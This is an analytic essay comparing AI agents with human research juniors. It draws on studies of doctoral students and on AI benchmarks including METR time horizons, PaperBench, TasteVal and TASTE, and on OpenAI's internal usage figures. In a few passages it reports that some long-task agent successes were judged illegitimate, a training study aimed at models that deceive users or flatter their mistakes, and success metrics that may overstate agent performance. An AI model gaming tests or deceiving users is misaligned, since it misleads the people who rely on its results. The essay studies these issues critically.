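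Ben works about 280 hours on the project and Ruth perhaps 15, so hours are a poor guide to what each contributed. Real AI research seems to have a similar imbalance. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers from companies, universities and non-profits. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest this takes much less time than writing and debugging code. Even the senior researchers did a lot of coding. A junior who can only write and debug code can therefore take over many hours of work on a project without being able to run it.

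The full report, Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), gives an example of further delegation, in which someone carries out an adviser's project idea and has to plan the experiments in detail. The interviewees disagreed about how formulaic such planning is.

One of them also raised a problem with AI agents that applies equally to interns. If an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Ruth had the same problem with Ben's six points, and solved it only because she knew of a case where the two versions should agree. A supervisor without such a check has to repeat part of the work or take the result on trust.

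### What professors say about students who struggle

Lovitts (2008), in *The Transition to Independent Research*, held focus groups with 55 professors in seven subjects, from biology to English, at two US universities. On average, they had been professors for 25 years and had advised 15 dissertations. She asked them about students who had become independent easily and students who had found it hard or never managed it.

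Those who found it hard were rarely short of intelligence in the ordinary sense, and many had excellent grades. A biologist pointed out that getting an A mostly means doing what you are told, which is poor preparation for working out what you need to know. An engineer said that students are used to problems with answers they can find fairly quickly, since otherwise nobody would have assigned them. A research problem may have no answer, or may take much longer to solve.

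Several professors described students who needed someone else to supply each step. One biology student did well when told to do A, B and C, but hated being asked what might come after A, and she dropped out. A psychology student arrived with a prestigious fellowship but couldn't solve practical problems in the laboratory. Other people eventually solved them for her, and she got her doctorate.

Other students could work alone but had no research ideas of their own. An economist was amazed at how many couldn't tell a good idea from a bad one. The professors thought that finding ideas without help was a "very powerful predictor" of whether someone would go on to produce research. One economist remembered a student with unremarkable grades who came to his office and suggested that a concept from the economist's course could solve a puzzle in international economics. The economist hadn't known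 about the puzzle, and specialists in international economics knew little about the concept.

Students also have to get used to failure. A physicist said that on some projects, 95% of the time goes into things that don't work. One psychology student was outstanding in the laboratory but refused to run any experiment that wasn't perfect, and left without a degree. An engineer said the frustrating period can last a year or more, but he had seen students who were about to quit become "fairly good researchers" after a few months of close help, sometimes daily.

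Doing research as an undergraduate helps less than one might expect. The science and engineering professors said they admitted only students with research experience, yet they complained that new students had little idea of what research was like. Lovitts concludes that undergraduate and graduate research must be very different experiences. Ben's summer suggests one reason, since his supervisor had chosen a question likely to give an answer in seven weeks. Undergraduate research does seem to teach people how a laboratory works. The professors said that students who had spent time around doctoral students and postdocs arrived knowing what others would expect of them.

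Some people graduate without ever becoming independent. A psychologist admitted that advisers sometimes feel they wrote the dissertation themselves, and an engineer said in confidence that standards vary drastically between advisers.

These accounts are detailed, but the professors already knew how each student had turned out, and that can change how the same behaviour looks. They criticised struggling students for constantly coming to them for direction, and praised a successful one for constantly seeking ideas and feedback from visitors. The students may really have asked for different things, but a professor might also remember frequent questions as neediness in a student who failed and as energy in one who did well.

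The professors were successful researchers, and Lovitts chose them because they had advised many students. She warns that professors who advise many students treat them differently than professors who advise few do. She also sorted their comments using her 2005 theory that creative work depends on intelligence, knowledge, thinking style, personality, motivation and environment. She thought the professors' descriptions matched the theory strikingly well, but sorting them into its categories would tend to make the match look closer.

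### Eight students in their first year

Hindsight is less of a problem when researchers ask about students who are still in training. For *Cognitive Apprenticeship and the Supervision of Science and Engineering Research Assistants* (2013), Maher, Gilmore and colleagues interviewed eight doctoral students and their supervisors in the spring of the students' first year. The researchers also scored a research proposal that each student wrote in the autumn and revised in the spring.

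Jin, a marine scientist, was already useful but far from independent. In less than a year he had produced results his supervisor considered good enough for a paper. Jin said that "the big decisions are decided by the professor", while he did the detailed work. His supervisor worried that he plunged into technicalities without explaining why they mattered. Lin, a chemist, worked hard and saw her supervisor every day, but he said she still had to learn "how to find a real scientific question, and how to start a project".

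Antonio, a civil engineer, had spent 14 years doing research at a university in Colombia before starting his doctorate. His supervisor could ask him whether something was possible, and Antonio would go away for days and return with a solution or a report of where he was stuck. Officially he was at the same stage as Jin and Lin, but he needed far less supervision.

John, a biologist, had the highest total score of the eight for his autumn proposal. By the end of the year, his supervisor was calling him "a drain on me" and had moved him to a master's degree. John said he avoided asking questions because he didn't want to seem ignorant, and his supervisor complained that he didn't communicate or look for ideas from other people. John also found the supervisor hard to approach, so John may not have been entirely to blame. A proposal couldn't show whether he would ask for help when he needed it.

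The raters knew whose proposals they were reading and generally scored the same student's work both times, so these scores are less reliable than the blind scores in the larger studies of doctoral students. The study also covered only eight students from one university, so we can't tell from it how common any of these problems are.

The interviews suggest how someone can remain a useful junior for a long time. Maher and colleagues expected supervisors to give students increasingly difficult tasks, with feedback on each, but in several cases supervisors seemed to assign whatever work the current experiment needed. If Jin is very good at the detailed work, his supervisor has good reason to keep giving it to him, and he may get little practice at making the big decisions.

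### Technicians and interpreters

In a larger study, 60% of 87 biology doctoral students in their third year still talked only about carrying out procedures and producing data. McCain and Roksa (2023), in *Beyond technical mastery*, classed these students as "technicians". The other 40% were "interpreters", who also talked about what their data meant or how their work fitted into the field. The classification draws on telephone interviews about the skills the students had developed, their strengths and their weaknesses.

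One technician said he was using many of the same techniques as before and getting better with practice. An interpreter said she no longer thought only about getting experiments done, and now asked what would make each one part of a story she could publish.

These labels record what students chose to mention, not their level of ability. One interpretive answer was enough to class a student as an interpreter, even if it described a weakness. Greg, for example, counted as an interpreter because he said he struggled to work out the right questions to ask, which had delayed his PhD. A student who was good at finding questions but answered by listing new techniques would have counted as a technician, even though that would have been a reasonable answer to the interviewers' question about "research-related skills".

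Of the 18 white men, 72% were classified as interpreters, compared with 31% of white women and 33% of students from under-represented ethnic groups. McCain and Roksa suspect that advisers give these groups different opportunities, but say their study can't explain the gap. Feldon's four-year study found no differences in skill by sex or ethnicity among students who started biology doctorates in the same year as these students. Perhaps white men are more likely to talk about themselves in the way senior scientists do, or perhaps the written proposals failed to capture a real difference in skill.

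Even so, three years into a doctorate, more than half the students answered three open questions about their research skills without mentioning what their results meant. The interviews took place only once, so they don't show how many of the technicians already thought more broadly or later learned to.

### Room to become independent

People may also fail to become independent because their jobs don't allow it. Laudel and Gläser (2008), in *From apprentice to colleague*, argue that a researcher has three careers at once: the series of problems they work on, their standing among other scientists, and the series of jobs they hold. These careers can advance at different rates. A new lecturer, for instance, may hold a post meant for an independent researcher while still working on ideas from a former adviser.

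A pilot study of early-career researchers in Australia found that such mismatches lengthened the transition to independence. A successful PhD and a period of concentrated research before a normal academic job helped most. The biggest obstacle was lack of time for research.

Most people in the sample both taught and did research, so it probably exaggerates how much teaching hinders researchers in general. The interviews were also conducted for another purpose, which left gaps in the information about independence. But the finding about time is plausible, since someone who spends two days a week on research may take much longer to become independent than an equally able person who spends five.

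### Knowledge that written instructions leave out

A junior can follow every written instruction and still fail because the instructions are incomplete. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins described this problem among physicists trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, in the early 1970s. He used the case to study tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully, or without realising that they need to.

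Collins later told Physics Today that everyone who tried to build the laser from written articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work. A large capacitor has to release its charge into the laser very quickly, and a long wire slows the current down. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too. Someone with only a circuit diagram, which didn't show how long the wire could be, would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a longer wire to it.

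Once physicists know that the length matters, they can say so in one sentence. This knowledge was tacit mainly because nobody had realised it was worth writing down. Other knowledge is harder to put into words. A psychologist in one of Lovitts's groups said that all doctoral students see the same professors and postdocs at work, but only some pick up what matters. He thought it was impossible to teach this directly.

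AI research has gaps of both kinds. Ruth's warning that the code cut off long documents was easy to put into words, but Ben wouldn't have found it in a paper. Owen reports that knowing how to organise a training run across many machines is vital for laboratories with large computing budgets, but that publications document it poorly. A newcomer can learn it quickly from a colleague who has done it, while someone equally able outside the laboratory might need months of trial and error.

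Doctoral students in biology labs often get this kind of hands-on help from postdocs, as Blaney, Kang and colleagues (2020) found in *Mentoring Relationships Between Doctoral Students and Postdocs in the Lab Sciences*.

### Research taste and slow feedback

Ruth had dropped four ideas before Ben arrived. At least three of them will probably never be tested, so she won't find out whether she was right to drop them. This is one reason taste in research questions is hard to learn.

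Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, sorts research skills by how quickly feedback arrives. A programmer who fixes a bug can usually see within minutes whether the fix worked. A researcher who designs a small experiment may find out the next day whether it was informative. Someone who chooses a project may not learn for months whether it was a good choice.

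People get far more practice at fixing bugs than at choosing projects. Someone who fixes three bugs each working day gets feedback on about 700 a year, while someone who chooses two projects a year gets feedback on ten choices in five years. The feedback on projects is also less clear, because a good question can fail through a bug or bad luck, and a mediocre one can produce an exciting result by chance. A beginner whose supervisor picks the projects gets even less practice, though watching how the choices turn out may help.

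People can speed this up to some extent. Ben could write down what he expects before each experiment and check how often he is right. He could also rank ten project ideas, ask Ruth to do the same, and discuss the ones they ranked differently. The ranking exercise would give him feedback in an afternoon, but only on how well his taste matched Ruth's, so he might learn her prejudices along with her good judgement.

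The evidence on whether taste keeps improving for decades is mixed, though the argument from feedback is plausible. If taste did keep improving, researchers' later papers should tend to do better, but Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Advisers' help may hide some of the improvement, or taste may improve mostly in the early years.

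A junior's judgment may not improve steadily. An engineer in Lovitts's study told his students that they would understand very little at first, and that after enough projects they would come to understand much more over a fairly short time. Only then would they be able to tell a good move from a bad one. Feldon's team found little sign of sudden jumps in students' scores, but those scores came from written proposals, which don't show how someone chooses between projects.

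### Trusting someone with one task at a time

Medicine has a practical way to deal with people who are ready for some work and not for other work. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors should judge trainees on what he called entrustable professional activities. These are whole pieces of work, such as taking a patient's history or handing a patient over to another team. For each activity, the supervisor decides how much supervision the trainee needs. The usual scale has five levels, which could also apply to designing an experiment:

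| Level | In medicine | Designing an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches someone else do it | Watches a senior researcher plan one |
| 2 | Does it with a supervisor in the room | Plans it together with the supervisor |
| 3 | Does it with a supervisor available if needed | Plans it alone, and the supervisor checks it before it runs |
| 4 | Does it without supervision | Plans and runs it without a check |
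| 5 | Supervises others | Checks other people's plans |

A trainee can be at different levels for different activities. Ben might be at level 4 for restarting crashed training runs, level 3 for writing code, level 2 for interpreting results and level 1 for choosing questions. These levels are more informative than calling him an intern, and Ruth can use them to see which work she has to check. Verderame and colleagues' scheme also rates people on many separate skills, but it describes what they can do rather than what someone is willing to let them do, as the medical scale does.

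A supervisor's willingness to check less depends on more than the trainee's skill. A cautious supervisor may keep a trainee at level 3 long after a colleague would have stopped checking, and any supervisor will check more when a mistake could hurt a patient or waste a month of computing time. It also depends on whether trainees know their limits. Ruth can safely check less of Ben's work if he comes to her when something looks wrong. John's reluctance to ask questions would have made him hard to trust with anything important, however good his proposal was.

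The scale suits medicine particularly well because most medical tasks recur. A supervisor can watch a junior doctor take twenty patient histories before deciding that the doctor can take the next one unobserved. Coding and routine experiments also recur often enough for this, but a doctoral student may choose only two or three projects before graduating. Supervisors therefore have very little evidence for deciding whether to trust a student's choice of question.

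### When a junior's work is worth the supervision

A supervisor can estimate whether it is worth handing over a task by comparing the hours it saves with the hours it costs:

net value = *qV* − *s* − (1 − *q*)*r*

Here *V* is the hours the supervisor would need to do the task alone, and *q* is the proportion of tasks for which the junior produces a usable result. The supervisor spends *s* hours on each task explaining it, guiding the work and checking it, and another *r* hours cleaning up whenever the result is unusable.

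Suppose, for illustration, that a task would take the supervisor 16 hours and the junior succeeds 60% of the time. Supervision takes 5 hours, and cleaning up after a failure takes 4. On average, the junior's successes save 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 hours per task. Subtracting 5 hours for supervision and an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 hours for cleanup leaves a gain of 3 hours.

This junior fails two tasks in five but still saves the supervisor time. With the same times per task, any success rate above 45% would save time. But the junior may have no independence, since the supervisor may be choosing and explaining every task and checking every result.

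The need for supervision limits how much such juniors can add. Each task takes 6.6 hours of the supervisor's time and produces work that would have taken the supervisor 9.6 hours. In a 40-hour week, the supervisor can oversee about six tasks, which together replace about 58 hours of the supervisor's own work. Hiring more juniors wouldn't help, because nobody would have time to supervise them.

Needing less help can matter more than succeeding more often. If the juniors never failed but still needed 5 hours of supervision per task, a supervisor's week would produce work worth 128 hours. If they still failed 40% of the time but needed only 1 hour per task, it would produce about 148 hours' worth. But a supervisor who spends only an hour on each task will probably miss some of the failures.

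The formula leaves out failures that the supervisor doesn't notice, which is a serious weakness. Ben's bug would have looked like a finding if Ruth hadn't asked about short documents. If one task in ten contains a hidden mistake that later takes 40 hours to sort out, these mistakes add an average of 4 hours per task, and the gain of 3 hours becomes a loss of 1.

Beginners can easily take up more of a supervisor's time than they save. If a new intern succeeds at 40% of the same tasks and needs 10 hours of supervision for each, the supervisor loses 6 hours per task. After four such tasks, the intern would have to complete eight at the better rate to make up the lost time, and a summer internship may end before then. This fits the reports of MATS mentors, nearly all of whom said another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

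Supervisors may still take on beginners because they enjoy teaching, hope to hire them later or feel a duty to train the next generation. The hours in *s* should include those that postdocs spend helping at the bench, not just the adviser's. The formula also leaves out a benefit that Antonio brought. After he arrived, his supervisor's other students began to work together more and became easier to manage.

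The formula also works only for tasks that the supervisor already knows are worth doing. The economics student who connected a concept from his course with a puzzle in another field didn't save his professor any hours, because the professor hadn't known the puzzle existed.

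## Controlled comparisons of AI systems with human researchers

A supervisor judges a junior researcher one project at a time, but evaluators can compare AI systems with people more directly by giving both the same task under similar conditions. In 2026 the best AI agents beat experienced researchers on research tasks that a computer could score. AI models did worse than people when the result depended on which research proposals experts preferred or expected to succeed.

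### How evaluators build a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task an AI system gets, and the choice of people can determine whether the system outperforms them. Suppose the task is to find a bug in a large program. The programmer who wrote the code finds it in 20 minutes, a skilled contractor who has never seen the code takes three hours, and a student gives up after a day. An agent that takes an hour is slower than the programmer, faster than the contractor and far better than the student.

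METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, mostly pays contractors to attempt the tasks it gives AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They are well past the intern stage, but they know almost nothing about the project when they start. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview, METR's David Rein says the contractors could plausibly encounter such a task at work but haven't done that exact one before. They use nearly the same terminal as the agent, with the same tools and the same rules on internet access.

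These conditions are fair in that neither side has background knowledge of the project. But people doing their ordinary jobs have a lot of it from earlier conversations and months of working on the same code, and METR accepts that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take at work.

### METR's time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To calculate it, METR first assembled more than a hundred self-contained tasks. The shortest, such as spotting which of several files contains a login key, take a person a second or two. Computing simple statistics from a data file takes 5 to 15 minutes. One of the harder tasks is to train a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out the standard method.

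METR asks people to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Leaving out people who fail makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Rein said METR had measured times for only about two thirds of its tasks and had estimated the rest.

Next, the agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. A simple version of the curve is:

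chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time people need, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the agent has a 50% chance of success), and *k* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and *k* = 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works. An agent with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

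METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period it covers, and every 130.8 days since 2023, which is nearly a sevenfold increase each year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR now estimates the post-2023 doubling time at about 129 days and the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the tasks it uses can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Metavert reports that METR judged some models likely to have horizons of 16 hours or more at 50% success, but only three to four hours at 80%.

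Stronger models have come out since then, so the best current horizon is presumably well above 16 hours. METR's tasks can't show how far above, because the latest models fail so few of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that the human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, since METR has more often had to guess them. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

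### Contractors and maintainers

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), includes a small test of how much knowledge of a project matters. Outside contractors and the project's maintainers fixed some of the same real problems in METR's code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

A job that takes a contractor 12 hours might therefore take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. An agent that can do the job has a 12-hour horizon measured against the contractor and perhaps a one-hour horizon measured against the maintainer. OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern has the same ambiguity, because a task that takes a skilled researcher "a few days" is much larger if the researcher already knows the project.

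The contractors' slowness doesn't make them interns, since Microsoft's senior hires also needed time to ramp up. When METR compares its time horizon to the work of a new hire or freelancer, it means someone who is new to the project but may have years of professional experience.

A time horizon of some hours doesn't translate directly into a career stage, because it describes the size of a job rather than how much supervision a person needs across many jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, so an agent can do well without choosing a question or noticing that the instructions were wrong. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists some of what such tests leave out, such as coordinating five projects at once or working on a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks,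 and that their performance fell substantially when graders assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

AI systems' time horizons would be easier to compare with career stages if someone measured people's time horizons too. A human intern would also fail many tasks that take a skilled researcher a day. METR's paper mentions a human time horizon only as a theoretical possibility.

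### When people overtook the agents

In early comparisons, the winner depended on how long each side worked. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR set seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

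The 32-hour human result is the best of several eight-hour attempts, not one continuous stretch of work. The researchers also split the agents' time into separate attempts. The comparison therefore shows that people gained more from extra attempts than agents did, but it is little evidence about a month-long project.

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave both the AI systems and the people more time. It asked AI agents to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, and scored them with rubrics that the papers' authors had helped to write. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6%, while people who held or were studying for a machine-learning PhD scored 41.4% after 48 hours, based on the best of three attempts. The model led at first, but people overtook it after about 24 hours.

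The agents probably led early because they could write code almost immediately, while people were still reading. After that, the agents improved little, whereas people used what they had learned from failed attempts. But both tests used 2024 models, and newer agents make better use of extra time.

### Designing experiments in 2026

Two of PaperBench's creators later built *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests whether models can choose good experiments. Its eight tasks include choosing data to train a language model and predicting which answers people prefer. The model or person being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code, so programming skill matters much less than in RE-Bench or PaperBench.

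The human researchers were 24 experts with research experience in their task's subject, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field before starting. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI models, or after 120 hours overall.

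Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing a human expert and a model each need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for salaries, the expert's cost equals about 75 hours' pay, or two working weeks.

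This comparison is demanding in one way, because it sets a model's average over six attempts per task against the best expert's result. But it covers only eight tasks, and the multipliers often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more. The newest models have also improved more at matching the experts' scores quickly than at beating them. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months.

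Agents now stall later than they did. After 30 hours of computing, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But the experts remained better at judging whether a result was meaningful. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

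An AI reviewer also labelled how original the solutions were. It found no completely new component in 540 solutions by the models or in any of the human experts' solutions. Most of the experts combined published methods. These tasks evidently reward good choices among known methods, so they can't show whether the models or the experts would be better at inventing new ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated four tasks without telling the models how the score worked or letting them see it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts were never tested without the score, so their results might have fallen as well.

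### Ideas for fixing alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents also needed only to choose among known methods to beat experienced researchers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

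The human participants were 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human idea. Five agents cost around $130 over that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

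However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, and the scoring made this a severe handicap. Chen and colleagues score a method on each safety test by the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They take the geometric mean across tests, so a method that closes half the gap on three tests but none of it on a fourth gets zero. A method also gets zero if it significantly harms the model's general abilities. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

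The best AI result for each problem is also the highest of about 150 scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of around three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Luck can't explain the whole result, because on all ten problems the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

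They also ran a fairer test of whether people's ideas help. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea but could later abandon it. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. But in both cases people had already picked the problem and decided how to measure success, which is most of what Ruth did before Ben started work.

### Choosing between research proposals

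Models have done much worse at predicting which research proposals people prefer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little or no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

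Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety provided the human judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers rated each one from 1 to 5, discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had rated at least two points apart with high confidence. To estimate human performance, they checked how often ratings from researchers who hadn't joined that person's discussion put the two proposals in the same order.

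Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The final test therefore leaves out most of the cases that people found hard. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that people could discuss their ratings but the models could not. Someone replying for the project agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is too short for a considered opinion.

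Fable 5's result also depends heavily on a small group of pairs. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged proposals on this anyway. Hiding the question improved their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap may therefore come from the models not following the instructions, and could be fairly easy to close.

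A deeper problem with using any of these scores to measure research taste is that nobody carried out the proposals. If the ten researchers shared a mistaken belief about which projects work, a model with better judgement would score lower.

### What happens when people try the ideas

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford dealt with this problem by having experts turn proposals into finished projects. In their earlier study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on seven topics in language-model research. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that its proposals were competitive with those of human experts, although the model was weaker at evaluating proposals. Reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

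*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or the model, and each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Other experts then reviewed the resulting short papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and on many measures the human ideas came out slightly ahead. With only 43 projects, a difference that small could be chance. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is better established, and it suggests that reviewers had overrated those ideas before they were carried out.

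Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, but *IdeaTaste*, a larger study from November 2026, found a similar weakness. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers by researchers in four areas of AI. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below 2026 papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Models could usually identify the subjects that people were working on, but had more trouble turning them into the specific approaches that researchers went on to pursue.

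Published papers make human ideas look better than they are, because researchers drop many projects that fail. A fairer comparison would use proposals that people wrote before starting work, including those they later abandoned. *IdeaTaste* also counts resemblance to human research as success, which could penalise a good idea that nobody else had thought of. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since reviewers gave their lowest ratings to the AI ideas that matched no human paper.

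### Why clear scoring matters

AI systems did best in the comparisons where they could test an idea and get a reliable score:

| Comparison | What the AI side could learn while working | Human side | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Score after each experiment | 24 experts, with the same computing budget | Best model |
| Chen and colleagues | Score after each method | 28 researchers, up to 8 hours, no scores | AI agents |
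| Baig and colleagues | Nothing | 10 fairly junior researchers, about 10 minutes per proposal | People |
| Si and colleagues, 2025 | Nothing | Experts' ideas, with 43 projects in total | Roughly equal |
| *IdeaTaste* | Nothing about whether an idea worked | Published research | People |

With a reliable score, an agent can succeed without knowing in advance which ideas are good. If only 2% of its ideas work and it tries 150 of them, there is a 95% chance that at least one will work, and the score will show which. Without a score, somebody has to pick an idea from the list. A random choice has a 2% chance of being right, and doing better than that takes research taste.

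Clear scoring also makes models easier to train. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that all the tasks in METR's original set could be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best on such tasks. Models have presumably been trained far more on such tasks than on judging proposals, for which feedback is slow even for people.

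Mistakes may also go unnoticed when results are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that both people and AI agents miss. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to this kind of research.

Still, scoring is only part of the explanation, because the comparisons differ in other ways. Only the agents could revise their methods in Chen's comparison, and only the researchers could talk to a colleague in Baig's. Swapping those conditions might have narrowed both gaps. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment with hidden scores comes closest to a direct test of scoring's effect, but it covered only four tasks and had no human participants. Having experts attempt those tasks without seeing the score would show whether people cope better than models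 when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

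## Records and staff judgements from AI companies using AI for research

Controlled comparisons use tasks designed as tests. AI companies can also record what happens when their staff use AI for ordinary research over many months. These records cover far more work than any experiment, but the companies choose the definitions, often have their own models sort the data, and publish only part of it.

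### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern "according to our measurements", but did not say which measurement it based this on. Most of the figures it published show how much its researchers use AI agents, and only a few show how well the agents perform.

| OpenAI's figure | What it measures | Does it test the intern definition? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, mid-August 2026 | Use | No |
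| Median researcher uses over $600 of AI a day | Use | No |
| More experiments per researcher than at any time since January 2025 | Activity | No |
| Rising success on researchers' tasks, January to July | Success | Partly |
| At least one human intervention in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Supervision | Partly |
| High-level planning a minimal share of agents' output | Type of work | No |

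The first figure, a ratio of 3.1, compares agents' running time with human working time. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday, so a single agent that ran day and night would log 21 agent-workdays a week. If the person using it worked five days, the ratio would be 4.2. OpenAI would therefore get a ratio of 3.1 if each researcher kept one agent running about three quarters of the time. An agent may do a day's work in an hour or spend all night on a mistaken assumption, so the ratio doesn't show that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three colleagues. It does show how fast use has grown, since the agents' total running time was still below total human working time before June.

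The spending figures have the same limitation. They use the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and they vary widely between people, with the top tenth of researchers using over $7,000 a day. The rise in experiments is a closer measure of research output, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing has also grown.

OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main internal channels for technical support. Several teams that held office hours for help with experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. AI agents have presumably taken over much of this troubleshooting, which would mean researchers find them reliable enough to try before asking a colleague.

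OpenAI had an AI agent classify how each task turned out, with tasks grouped by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. That omission could matter a lot in research. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 50 succeed, 20 fail and 30 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate would be 50% if they were all failures. The trend is also hard to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate. They may have given agents harder tasks as their trust grew, which would hide some of the improvement, or they may have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

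The intervention figure comes closest to measuring supervision, but it counts a one-line hint the same as a complete change of plan. It also covers only successful tasks that would take a person at most one working day. OpenAI doesn't discuss interventions on the longer tasks that the intern definition includes.

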